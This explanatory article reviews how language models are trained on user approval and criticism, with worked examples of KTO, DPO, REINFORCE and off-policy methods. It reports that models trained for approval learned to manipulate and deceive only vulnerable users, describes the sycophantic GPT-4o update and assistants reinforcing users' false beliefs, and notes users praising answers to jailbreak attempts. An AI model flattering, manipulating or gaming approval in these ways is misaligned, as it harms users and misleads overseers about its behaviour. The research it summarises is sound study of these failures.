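Users' reasons for a thumbs down were not simply the opposites of their reasons for a thumbs up. They most often praised an answer for being accurate, but only about one complaint in nine concerned a factual error. The most common complaint was about length, though users also often praised comprehensive detail. If a user gives a thumbs down to a correct answer because it rambles, a symmetric learner makes the whole answer less likely, including the correct facts.

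Claude Opus 4.7, not the users, suggested a reason for each case, and the researchers grouped the suggestions and had people check them. The share of complaints about length may also be too high. One of the researchers' rules for spotting dissatisfaction flags users who reply too quickly to have read the answer, which is more likely when the answer is long. If that rule supplied many of the negative cases, long answers would be overrepresented among them.

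Outsiders often can't tell from reading a conversation whether the user's reaction was good or bad. Three people with customer service experience each judged 50 cases, half of them positive, and were right 66 to 74 per cent of the time. The reaction evidently depends partly on the user. When Hong and colleagues told language models to infer what sort of person was asking before judging the answer, accuracy rose by an average of 4.5 percentage points.

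Refusals account for little of the criticism. Liu and colleagues found that models refused in fewer than 3 per cent of the cases they sampled, and about as often before praise as before criticism. But requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, and when the researchers read them, they found users praising the model for complying with requests it should have refused. In the LMSYS data, many of the praised answers were responses to attempts to get round a model's safety rules.

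The meaning of praise also depends on where the data comes from. Many LMSYS users were testing models, and the requests whose answers they praised were of lower quality than average, meaning less specific or less demanding. In WildChat, where people mostly wanted help with everyday tasks, they praised answers to the highest-quality requests. A developer who trained on praise from both would reward the model for answering hard questions well and also for complying with attempts to misuse it.

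None of these categories covers agreement with the user. An answer that confirms what she already believes will look accurate to her, even if it is wrong.

### Training a model to win approval

A sycophantic model tells users what they want to hear. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) tested how far this could go by training language models to maximise approval from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

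A small calculation shows why such targeting pays. Suppose an honest answer earns +0.5 from every user, while a manipulative one earns +1 from the vulnerable 2 per cent and −1 from the rest. The average rating depends on which users the model manipulates:

| Behaviour | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | 0.50 |
| Manipulates everyone | −0.96 |
| Manipulates only vulnerable users | 0.51 |

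Criticism from the other 98 per cent stops the model from manipulating them, but it does not protect the vulnerable users, who never complain. Manipulating these users earns twice as much reward as being honest with them, so training steadily strengthens the behaviour in their conversations. A developer who looks only at the average reward would see it rise by 0.01.

The experiment shows that a model can learn to treat users differently depending on what each will approve of. Because the users were simulated, it can't measure how many real people would reward manipulation. Real users soon provided a test of the milder problem, sycophancy.

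### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version.

The update added a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs down usually means something went wrong, but that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update also changed how the model used memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. According to the company's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial by itself, but together they may have weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory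 also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

An example with invented numbers shows how changes that are harmless alone might combine in this way. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.4 higher than a flattering one, and user ratings score the flattering answer 0.4 higher. If the main signal has 70 per cent of the weight and ratings have 30 per cent, the honest answer still scores higher overall, by 0.28 − 0.12 = 0.16. Now suppose another change adds a second signal that also scores the flattering answer 0.4 higher and has 30 per cent of the weight. This leaves the main signal with 40 per cent, and the flattering answer scores higher by 0.24 − 0.16 = 0.08. OpenAI published neither the real weights nor results for the update without the ratings, so its account doesn't establish how much of the change the ratings caused.

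OpenAI's checks before release also failed. The model did well on the company's standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI decided to release it. The company normally judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so the kind of user approval that helped train the model probably also helped get it released.

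Afterwards, OpenAI announced several changes, none of which requires it to stop using the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. It said it would add tests for sycophancy and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to testers' judgement and, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model before launch. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give much more weight to long-term satisfaction.

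### Approval that comes before regret

A later study of another assistant, Anthropic's Claude, shows why short-term approval can mislead. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions from late 2024 to late 2025, looking for conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, replace her moral judgement or take over a personal decision. In some, for example, the assistant confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting her, or wrote every message she sent to a romantic partner. All three kinds received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

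Among conversations with signs that harm had already happened, approval was still above average when users appeared to have adopted a false belief. But it was well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or judgements in ways that didn't reflect their own values. Sharma and colleagues point out that these conversations often contained expressions of regret. A thumbs down can therefore reflect harm that the user has noticed, but someone who still believes a falsehood has no reason to give one.

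These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. People who ask for help with personal problems may just be more grateful. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test, using a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts that invited the assistant to take over a user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the reward model to pick the best answer from larger and larger sets. If the reward model favoured harmful answers, as users appeared to, the proportion of harmful answers picked should have risen as the sets grew. It did not change substantially, which suggests that the reward model neither encouraged harmful answers nor prevented them.

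### Is criticism the more useful half?

If praise can reward flattery and misuse, a developer might prefer to learn only from criticism. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested how much criticism helps a model repair an answer. They took good answers to 500 difficult questions and planted errors in them, for example by deleting a condition from a database command so that it would erase every account, not just the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve the answers, with or without criticism. The table shows how often the models fixed the planted error.

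| Criticism the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B, a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| The answer is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| What is wrong and how to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Telling the model only that its answer was wrong, which is about all a thumbs down conveys, gave roughly a third of the benefit of a full correction. The smaller model gained more from every kind of criticism because it found fewer errors by itself. Unlike real criticism, the criticism in this test was always right. In another test, which used 1,000 pieces of feedback from real conversations, success rose from 70 to 89 per cent for the larger model and from 26 to 53 per cent for the smaller one. Those figures are less reliable because the language model that classified each problem as solved or unsolved agreed only weakly with a human checker on the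 real conversations, though it agreed well on the planted errors.

Repairing one answer is easier than learning from it. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite answers that users had criticised, either with the criticism in view or from the original request alone, and trained two smaller models on the results. For comparison, they also trained on rewritten answers from random conversations. They used two tests: MT-Bench, which has 80 short questions, and WildBench, which has longer and harder requests from real users. These are the results for the WildChat data:

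| Training data | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Random answers, rewritten | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten without the criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| Criticised answers, rewritten with the criticism | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

Of the three training methods, using the criticism gave the best results on the short questions but the worst on the hard ones, where Vicuna scored lower than it had before training. Choosing criticised answers instead of random ones didn't help on the hard test, so complaints were a poor guide to which examples the models most needed. Liu and colleagues suggest that a model trained on complaints learns to guess unstated wishes, which may make it worse at following a detailed request as written.

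Another explanation, from the 2026 study, is that automatic judges undervalue the corrections. Don-Yehiya and colleagues selected the cases in which the larger model fixed a planted error only when it had received criticism. When a stronger model was asked which version was better, it chose the corrected one just 55 per cent of the time, and in real conversations 34 per cent. The judge tended to favour changes of style, and it did worst on errors that a similar model couldn't find unaided. Liu's team also relied on automatic judges, so they may have underestimated the value of criticism. But the same judge scored both of their tests, and on one of them it preferred the models trained with criticism, so bias in the judge is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

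Much criticism also applies only to the person who gives it. A user might ask for a pasta recipe and then complain that it isn't vegan. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to pick out the feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question, and only 48 per cent qualified. The rest could help an assistant that remembers individual users, but in a shared model it would impose one person's preferences on everybody.

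Praise, unlike criticism, comes with a complete answer that the model can copy. In their 2024 study, Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained three models on 8,448 examples of positive feedback and no criticism. A human judge preferred the trained models' answers to the originals' in 69 to 82 per cent of comparisons. However, the original models had been trained only to continue text, not to act as chat assistants, so almost any set of reasonable conversations might have improved them. The result shows that praised answers are usable examples, but it doesn't show that they are better examples than answers chosen at random.

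## How should training weigh approved and rejected answers?

A developer who has collected thumbs up and thumbs down has to decide how strongly each should change the model. Equal and opposite weights, +1 and −1, have unequal effects because a language model's probabilities always add up to 100 per cent, and any probability one answer loses must go to others.

### One step up and one step down

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a question and gives A 60 per cent of the time, B 30 per cent and C 10 per cent. It calculates these probabilities from a score z for each answer, using a formula called softmax:

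π(v) = exp(z_v) / Σ exp(z)

A real language model does this for each token in turn rather than for whole answers, but the arithmetic is the same. The basic training rule is REINFORCE. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it, the rule takes a step in the direction that raises the log-probability of the answer the model gave, and multiplies that step by how good the answer was. COACH uses the same rule with a trainer's feedback as the multiplier.

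The log-probability of the rated answer y is z_y − log Σ exp(z). Its slope is 1 − π(y) with respect to that answer's own score, and −π(v) with respect to the score of any other answer v. With feedback f and a step of size 1, the scores therefore change as follows:

- the rated answer's score changes by f × (1 − π(y));
- every other answer's score changes by −f × π(v).

If a user praises C, its score rises by 0.9, while A's falls by 0.6 and B's by 0.3. If she criticises C, the same three numbers apply with their signs reversed. The scores move symmetrically, but the probabilities do not:

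| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before feedback | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| After praise for C | 41% | 28% | 31% |
| After criticism of C | 71% | 26% | 3% |

Praise raises C's probability by 21 points, while criticism lowers it by only 7. Criticism also lowers B's probability by nearly 4 points, although the user said nothing about B. It raises the scores of both A and B, but it raises A's by more because A was already more likely. A therefore gains all the probability that B and C lose.

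The outcome depends on which answer the user criticises. If she had criticised A, the model would have ended at 44, 44 and 12 per cent. Criticising a likely answer spreads probability over the alternatives, while criticising an unlikely one can concentrate it on the most likely answer.

The imbalance grows when the program repeats the same update. In this table, "push" means the change the next update would make to C's score.

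| Updates so far | C after praise | Next push | A, B and C after criticism | Next push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | +0.90 | 60%, 30%, 10% | −0.90 |
| 1 | 31% | +0.69 | 71%, 26%, 3% | −0.97 |
| 2 | 56% | +0.44 | 80%, 19%, 0.6% | −0.99 |
| 3 | 71% | +0.29 | 89%, 11%, 0.1% | −1.00 |
| 5 | 84% | +0.16 | 98%, 2%, under 0.01% | −1.00 |

The push has size 1 − π(C) for both praise and criticism. Praise makes C more likely, so the push shrinks and the model stabilises. Criticism makes C less likely, so the push grows towards its maximum, even when the model almost never gives C. After five criticisms of C, the model almost never gives B.

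This runaway effect occurs when a program keeps training on a stored answer, but not when the model must produce the answer itself before it can be criticized. The model then gives C with probability π(C), so the average push is π(C) × (1 − π(C)), which falls from 0.09 to less than 0.03 after one criticism. Researchers call training on the current model's own answers on-policy, and training on answers from another source, such as an older version of the model, off-policy. Stored user ratings quickly become off-policy because the model changes during training and the rated answers don't.

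### KTO and unbalanced ratings

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for training on single answers marked as desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after two psychologists who studied how people judge gambles. Their prospect theory holds that people compare an outcome with a reference point and feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. In their 1992 experiments, the typical person weighed losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains.

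KTO compares the model with a frozen copy from before training, called the reference model. For an answer y to a prompt x, it calculates:

r = log [ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ]

This number is positive if training has made the answer more likely and negative if it has made it less likely. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over answers that the current model would give. This average is known as the KL divergence, and it measures how far the model has drifted from its starting point. The value of an answer is then:

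- desirable: v = λ_D × σ(β(r − z₀))
- undesirable: v = λ_U × σ(β(z₀ − r))

The function σ converts any number to a number between 0 and 1. The weights λ_D and λ_U apply to desirable and undesirable answers, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. The loss, which training tries to minimise, is the average of λ − v, where λ is λ_D or λ_U, depending on the answer's label.

The reference point, z₀, discourages the model from raising the probability of a desirable answer by drifting far from where it started, because such drift also raises z₀, which cancels the gain. Calculating z₀ exactly would be slow, so the program estimates it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts in the same batch. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed the reference point, the model's score fell by 4.0 points on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, and by 3.6 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning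 tasks.

KTO also weakens the push against a rejected answer as that answer becomes less likely, which REINFORCE does not do. The push is proportional to σ(1 − σ), which is largest when r equals z₀ and shrinks as r moves away in either direction. Suppose β is 0.1, the usual setting, and z₀ is zero. Once the log-probability of a rejected answer has fallen by 20, the push is 42 per cent of its original size, and after a fall of 50 it is under 3 per cent. Such falls are possible because the log-probability of an answer is a sum over all its tokens. But the push also shrinks for a desirable answer that has become very unlikely under the model. This is useful if the answer was mislabelled, but harmful if the model needed to learn it and it was hard to learn.

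Ethayarajh and colleagues set both weights to 1 by default. For unbalanced data, they recommend making the total weight of the desirable answers 1 to 1.5 times that of the undesirable ones:

1 ≤ (λ_D × n_D) / (λ_U × n_U) ≤ 1.5

Here n_D and n_U are the numbers of desirable and undesirable answers. Suppose a developer has extracted 1,000 positive and 15,000 negative reactions from users' messages, about the ratio that Don-Yehiya and colleagues found in public chats. With equal weights, criticism would make up 94 per cent of the total weight. If λ_U stays at 1, λ_D should be between 15 and 22.5. Setting λ_D to 18 gives praise a total weight of 18,000 and criticism 15,000, a ratio of 1.2. If the developer instead had 700 positive ratings and 300 negative ones, they could keep λ_D at 1 and set λ_U to 2, for a ratio of about 1.17.

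The recommended range slightly favours approved answers, whereas prospect theory would suggest favouring rejected ones. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that on most benchmarks, producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones. For a task such as preventing toxic output, they say rejected answers may need the larger total weight.

They found the range by experiment, and their results show that it is only a starting point. With equal numbers of desirable and undesirable answers, the model scored 52.6 on BIG-Bench Hard when λ_D was 1. Raising λ_D to 1.33, inside the range, lowered the score to 45.4, while reducing it to 0.75, outside the range, lowered the score only to 50.6. The best setting also varied from test to test.

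KTO performed well even when the data were extremely imbalanced. When the researchers discarded 90 per cent of the desirable answers and set λ_D to 13.33, a 7-billion-parameter model still did better than one trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard method that needs pairs of answers. In another test, they kept only one answer per prompt, which cut the data by 72 per cent. The KTO model won 63 per cent of comparisons with a set of reference answers and the DPO model won 60 per cent, though the margins of error overlap.

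However, the experiments used comparisons rather than real thumbs up and down. Ethayarajh and colleagues split each pair, marking the preferred answer as desirable and the other as undesirable, and they call this assumption naive. The losing answer may still be good. The weights also correct only for the number of each kind of rating, not for what users meant by them.

In one of their comparisons, a symmetric learner did well. They used rewards of +1 and −1 with a variant of PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that limits how far training can move the model. The variant did as well as DPO on every model they tried except the largest, which had 30 billion parameters. It was unstable and sensitive to its settings, but limiting how far the model can move evidently prevents some of the harm that equal weights would otherwise do.

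### Criticism that spills over

DPO learns from pairs in which a rater preferred one answer, y⁺, to another, y⁻. Its loss is:

−log σ( β log [π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻)] )

The training loss depends only on the gap between the two answers' likelihoods, so it can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as long as the rejected answer's likelihood falls faster. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. The lost probability goes to other answers, which may be better or worse than these two.

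This could not happen if each answer had an independent score, as A, B and C did. DPO would then raise the preferred answer's score, lower the rejected one's and leave the others unchanged, so the preferred answer would always become more likely. In a real model, the scores depend on shared internal numbers, so changing one answer's score also changes the scores of similar answers.

For example, suppose a model can reply "No", "Never" or "Yes", and one internal number, h, affects all three scores. Raising h by 1 lowers the score of "Never" by 2, lowers that of "No" by 1 and raises that of "Yes" by 1. A rater prefers "No" to "Never". The way to widen the gap between them is to raise h:

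| | No | Never | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 85% | 10% | 5% |
| After raising h by 1 | 68% | 3% | 29% |

"No" is now 23 times as likely as "Never", compared with 8.5 times before, so the training has succeeded by its own measure. But the model also outputs "Yes" almost six times as often as before. The criticism causes all of this, because under the gradient rule, criticism of "Never" alone would raise h by 1 in this example, while praise for "No" alone would leave it unchanged.

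Razin and colleagues found the same effect in real models. They trained each model on a single prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and a single pair of one-word replies. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85 per cent to as low as 1 per cent, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98 to 39 per cent, and words such as "No" and "Never" gained. These figures reflect the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs, so the final probabilities may have been higher.

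Displacement can also be harmless. Llama-3-8B's probability of "Yes" fell from 99 to 3 per cent when the rejected word was "No", but the probability went to other spellings, such as lowercase "yes".

In a larger experiment, Razin and colleagues used preference training to try to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on a standard set of such requests instead fell from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent, because the training had shifted probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. A developer could therefore have labelled every pair correctly and still made the model less safe.

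The researchers find the pairs responsible by measuring how similar the model's internal representations of the two answers are. Their measure, the CHES score, adds up the representations for each answer, takes the dot product of the two sums and subtracts the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. When a pair scores high, training the model to make the rejected answer less likely will probably make the preferred one less likely too. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented the loss of refusals more effectively than adding training to imitate the preferred answers.

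### Learning from one kind of feedback

A developer can avoid the risks of training on negative feedback by discarding the rejected answers and training the model to imitate the approved ones. *Dialogue Learning With Human-In-The-Loop* (2016) compared this method with REINFORCE, which also uses the incorrect answers. Imitation is stable because the updates shrink as the model learns the approved answers, but the model learns nothing from its mistakes.

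Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, designed a method that can use either signal or both. The model maximises:

α × (average log π of accepted answers) − (1 − α) × (average log π of rejected answers) − β × KL(π_ref, π)

If α is 1, the model learns only from accepted answers, and if α is 0, only from rejected ones. The last term penalises the model for departing from the reference model. Rejected answers don't have to be paired with accepted ones, so the numbers of each can differ.

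The penalty follows from how the researchers define the goal. An answer either succeeds or fails, so its chance of success is 1 minus its chance of failure. The ideal new model is the reference model with the failures removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled. If a user rejects C in the original example, A and B should rise from 60 and 30 per cent to 67 and 33. B stays half as likely as A, whereas five plain criticisms left B with 2 per cent. The penalty prevents such a large drop because it grows whenever the model stops giving answers that the reference model gave.

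In simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid figure walk, Abdolmaleki and colleagues confirmed that a model trained only on rejections needed a β above 1 to learn effectively. Without the penalty, its performance could quickly collapse. β made little difference when a model was trained only on accepted actions.

Their clearest evidence for using rejections comes from a robot that stacks objects. They had recordings of 140,000 attempts, many of them bad, and labelled the steps in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. They then trained the robot on different combinations:

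| What the robot learned from | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Imitating all the recordings | 24 |
| Accepted steps only | 27 |
| Imitation and accepted steps | 26 |
| Imitation and rejected steps | 77 |
| Imitation, accepted steps and rejected steps | 93 |

The accepted steps added little, because the labelled part of the data had few good examples and the robot was still learning to imitate the bad ones. The rejected steps showed the robot which recorded actions to avoid. The researchers acknowledge that they constructed the data to make this effect strong and that it may be weaker in more natural settings.

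They also trained a language model, Gemma 2B, on 500,000 prompts. A reward model ranked four answers to each prompt, and the program accepted the top two and rejected the others. The model learned faster from both signals than from either alone. But the model trained on both was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, and partway through training it began to do worse in comparisons judged by GPT-4.

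### Training on mistakes alone

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, tested the two signals separately in mathematics. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 7,500 problems, with eight attempts at each. A program scored each final answer +1 if correct and −1 if wrong. One version of the model learned only from its correct answers, and another only from its wrong ones.

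The researchers measured how often a model solved a problem within a given number of attempts. Success in one attempt shows how reliable the model is, while success within 256 also shows how varied its approaches are. PPO and GRPO, another common method, learned from both kinds of answer. The table gives the percentage of problems solved from the MATH test set and two competitions.

| Training | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME 2025, 1 try | AIME 2025, 256 tries | AMC23, 1 try | AMC23, 256 tries |
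|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
| Correct answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Wrong answers, plus correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

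A model trained only on rejected answers did almost as well in one attempt as models trained on both approved and rejected answers. It also kept the variety in its answers that was lost when training used only approved ones. Some of the differences are small, and AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem changes the score by 3.3 points.

This seems to contradict the example in which criticism of C left the model with little besides A, but Zhu and colleagues trained on-policy. A model trained on its own sampled answers receives most of its criticism for its common mistakes, and criticising a common answer spreads probability over the others. Once the model stops making a mistake, that criticism stops. In their analysis of the update, the push on an answer has the answer's own probability as a factor, so it shrinks as the answer becomes rare.

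Training on criticism alone also depends on what the model has already learned. In the cake game, one criticism gave an untrained robot very little information about which of the other actions was right. But a model already trained on mathematics ranks the alternatives sensibly, so criticizing a wrong step makes the next best one more likely. Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models, which are strong at this kind of reasoning, and they say that other models might respond differently. They also found that performance declined noticeably when training on mistakes alone continued for hundreds of updates.

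Adding a small reward for correct answers prevented that decline. This version, Weighted-REINFORCE, gives the best overall results in the table. According to *AGPO* (2026), the method in effect assigns a reward of +λ to a correct answer and −1 to a wrong one, and Zhu and colleagues set λ to 0.1.

Weighted-REINFORCE balances praise and criticism very differently from the advice for KTO. Suppose six of a model's eight answers are correct. Weighted-REINFORCE gives praise a total weight of 0.6 and criticism a total of 2, a ratio of 0.3, whereas the recommended ratio for KTO is at least 1. GRPO subtracts the average reward, which is 0.75 if a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Before a further rescaling, each correct answer gets 0.25 and each wrong one −0.75, so the totals are equal in size. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives this balance for any share of correct answers. No single ratio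 suits every case, since KTO learns from a fixed set of answers, while Weighted-REINFORCE learns from mistakes the model is still making.

### Mistakes the model no longer makes

*Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues, 2025) studies how the balance between approved and rejected answers should change when the answers come from an older model. Its method, AsymRE, multiplies each update by r − V, where r is the reward and V is a baseline the designer chooses. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the model learns only from correct answers when V is 0 and only from wrong ones when V is 1.

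When training is on-policy, the baseline makes no difference to the average update. The effects of a shift cancel out, just as a trainer's general leniency cancels out in COACH. Off-policy they don't, and the baseline changes what the model finally learns. Suppose that A, B and C still have probabilities of 60, 30 and 10 per cent, that A is wrong, and that B and C are both right. The average reward is 0.4. The formula that Arnal and colleagues derive for a simple softmax model gives these final results:

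| Baseline | Weight of a right answer | Weight of a wrong answer | Final A, B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0%, 75%, 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0%, 90%, 10% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 | 0%, 100%, 0% |

The model learns to avoid A in all three cases. But as the baseline rises, it also stops giving C, which was right but rare. Arnal and colleagues prove that training improves on the old model whenever the baseline is below the average reward. At or above the average reward, the range of answers shrinks abruptly, usually to one, and improvement is no longer guaranteed. A very low baseline slows learning. They conclude that off-policy training should emphasize successes more than failures, because a model has little to learn from failures it would be unlikely to produce. They report that tests on Llama and Qwen models with 8 and 3 billion parameters support this.

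Lowering the baseline turns out to be closely related to the penalty in Abdolmaleki's method. If the designer lowers the baseline by δ, every update gains an extra term:

(r − V + δ) log π(y) = (r − V) log π(y) + δ log π(y)

The extra term adds a small positive weight to every answer the older model gave, right or wrong. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) both interpret it as imitation of the older model. The KL penalty has the same effect, since reducing KL(π_ref, π) also raises the average log-probability of the reference model's answers. Both methods therefore limit the damage from negative feedback by keeping the model's earlier answers likely.

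Others doubt that a lower baseline is enough. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that guaranteeing stable learning generally requires a baseline as low as the worst reward, which would leave no negative feedback. Its method instead weights positive and negative examples by different rules. *ASymPO* (2026) points out that even balanced weights can have unbalanced effects, because each weight multiplies an answer's log-probability. If the current model assigns much lower probabilities to the rejected answers than to the approved ones, the rejected answers can dominate the loss.

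*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compares AsymRE with GRPO on off-policy data and reports mixed results. AsymRE averaged 48.4 across seven mathematics tests, against 46.4 for GRPO. It scored higher on four of them, including MATH500 (79.2 against 70.2), but lower on all three sets of competition problems from AMC and AIME, including AIME 2025 (14.2 against 18.5).

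### Checkers and people

The rewards in these mathematics experiments came from automatic checkers, which grade every answer by the same standard and make few mistakes. Users rate only a few answers, and their standards vary.

A −1 has the same effect on the scores whether it comes from a person or a program, so the arithmetic of the updates also applies to human feedback. The warning about off-policy training probably matters even more for human ratings than for mathematics, because a program can check a new mathematical answer in moments, while a developer may train for a long time on ratings that users gave to an earlier model.

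The success of training on mistakes alone is less likely to carry over to human feedback. It depends on criticism stopping once the model has improved, which requires a judge who is almost always right. Suppose people rate 1,000 answers and misjudge 8.5 per cent of them, the error rate that Loftin and colleagues estimated for their volunteers. If 900 of the answers are correct, people will criticise about 92 wrong answers and 77 correct ones. If 950 are correct, they will criticise about 46 wrong answers and 81 correct ones, so most of the criticism will be mistaken. A model that learned only from criticism would then be pushed away from good answers more often than from bad ones, with no praise to offset this.

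A reward model trained on people's ratings can score every answer, but Zhu and colleagues note that training programs often subtract a batch's average score from each reward. An answer that scores 0.7 then counts as a success in a batch that averages 0.6 and as a failure in one that averages 0.8. A developer who gives successes and failures different weights would therefore treat the same answer differently depending on the others in its batch.
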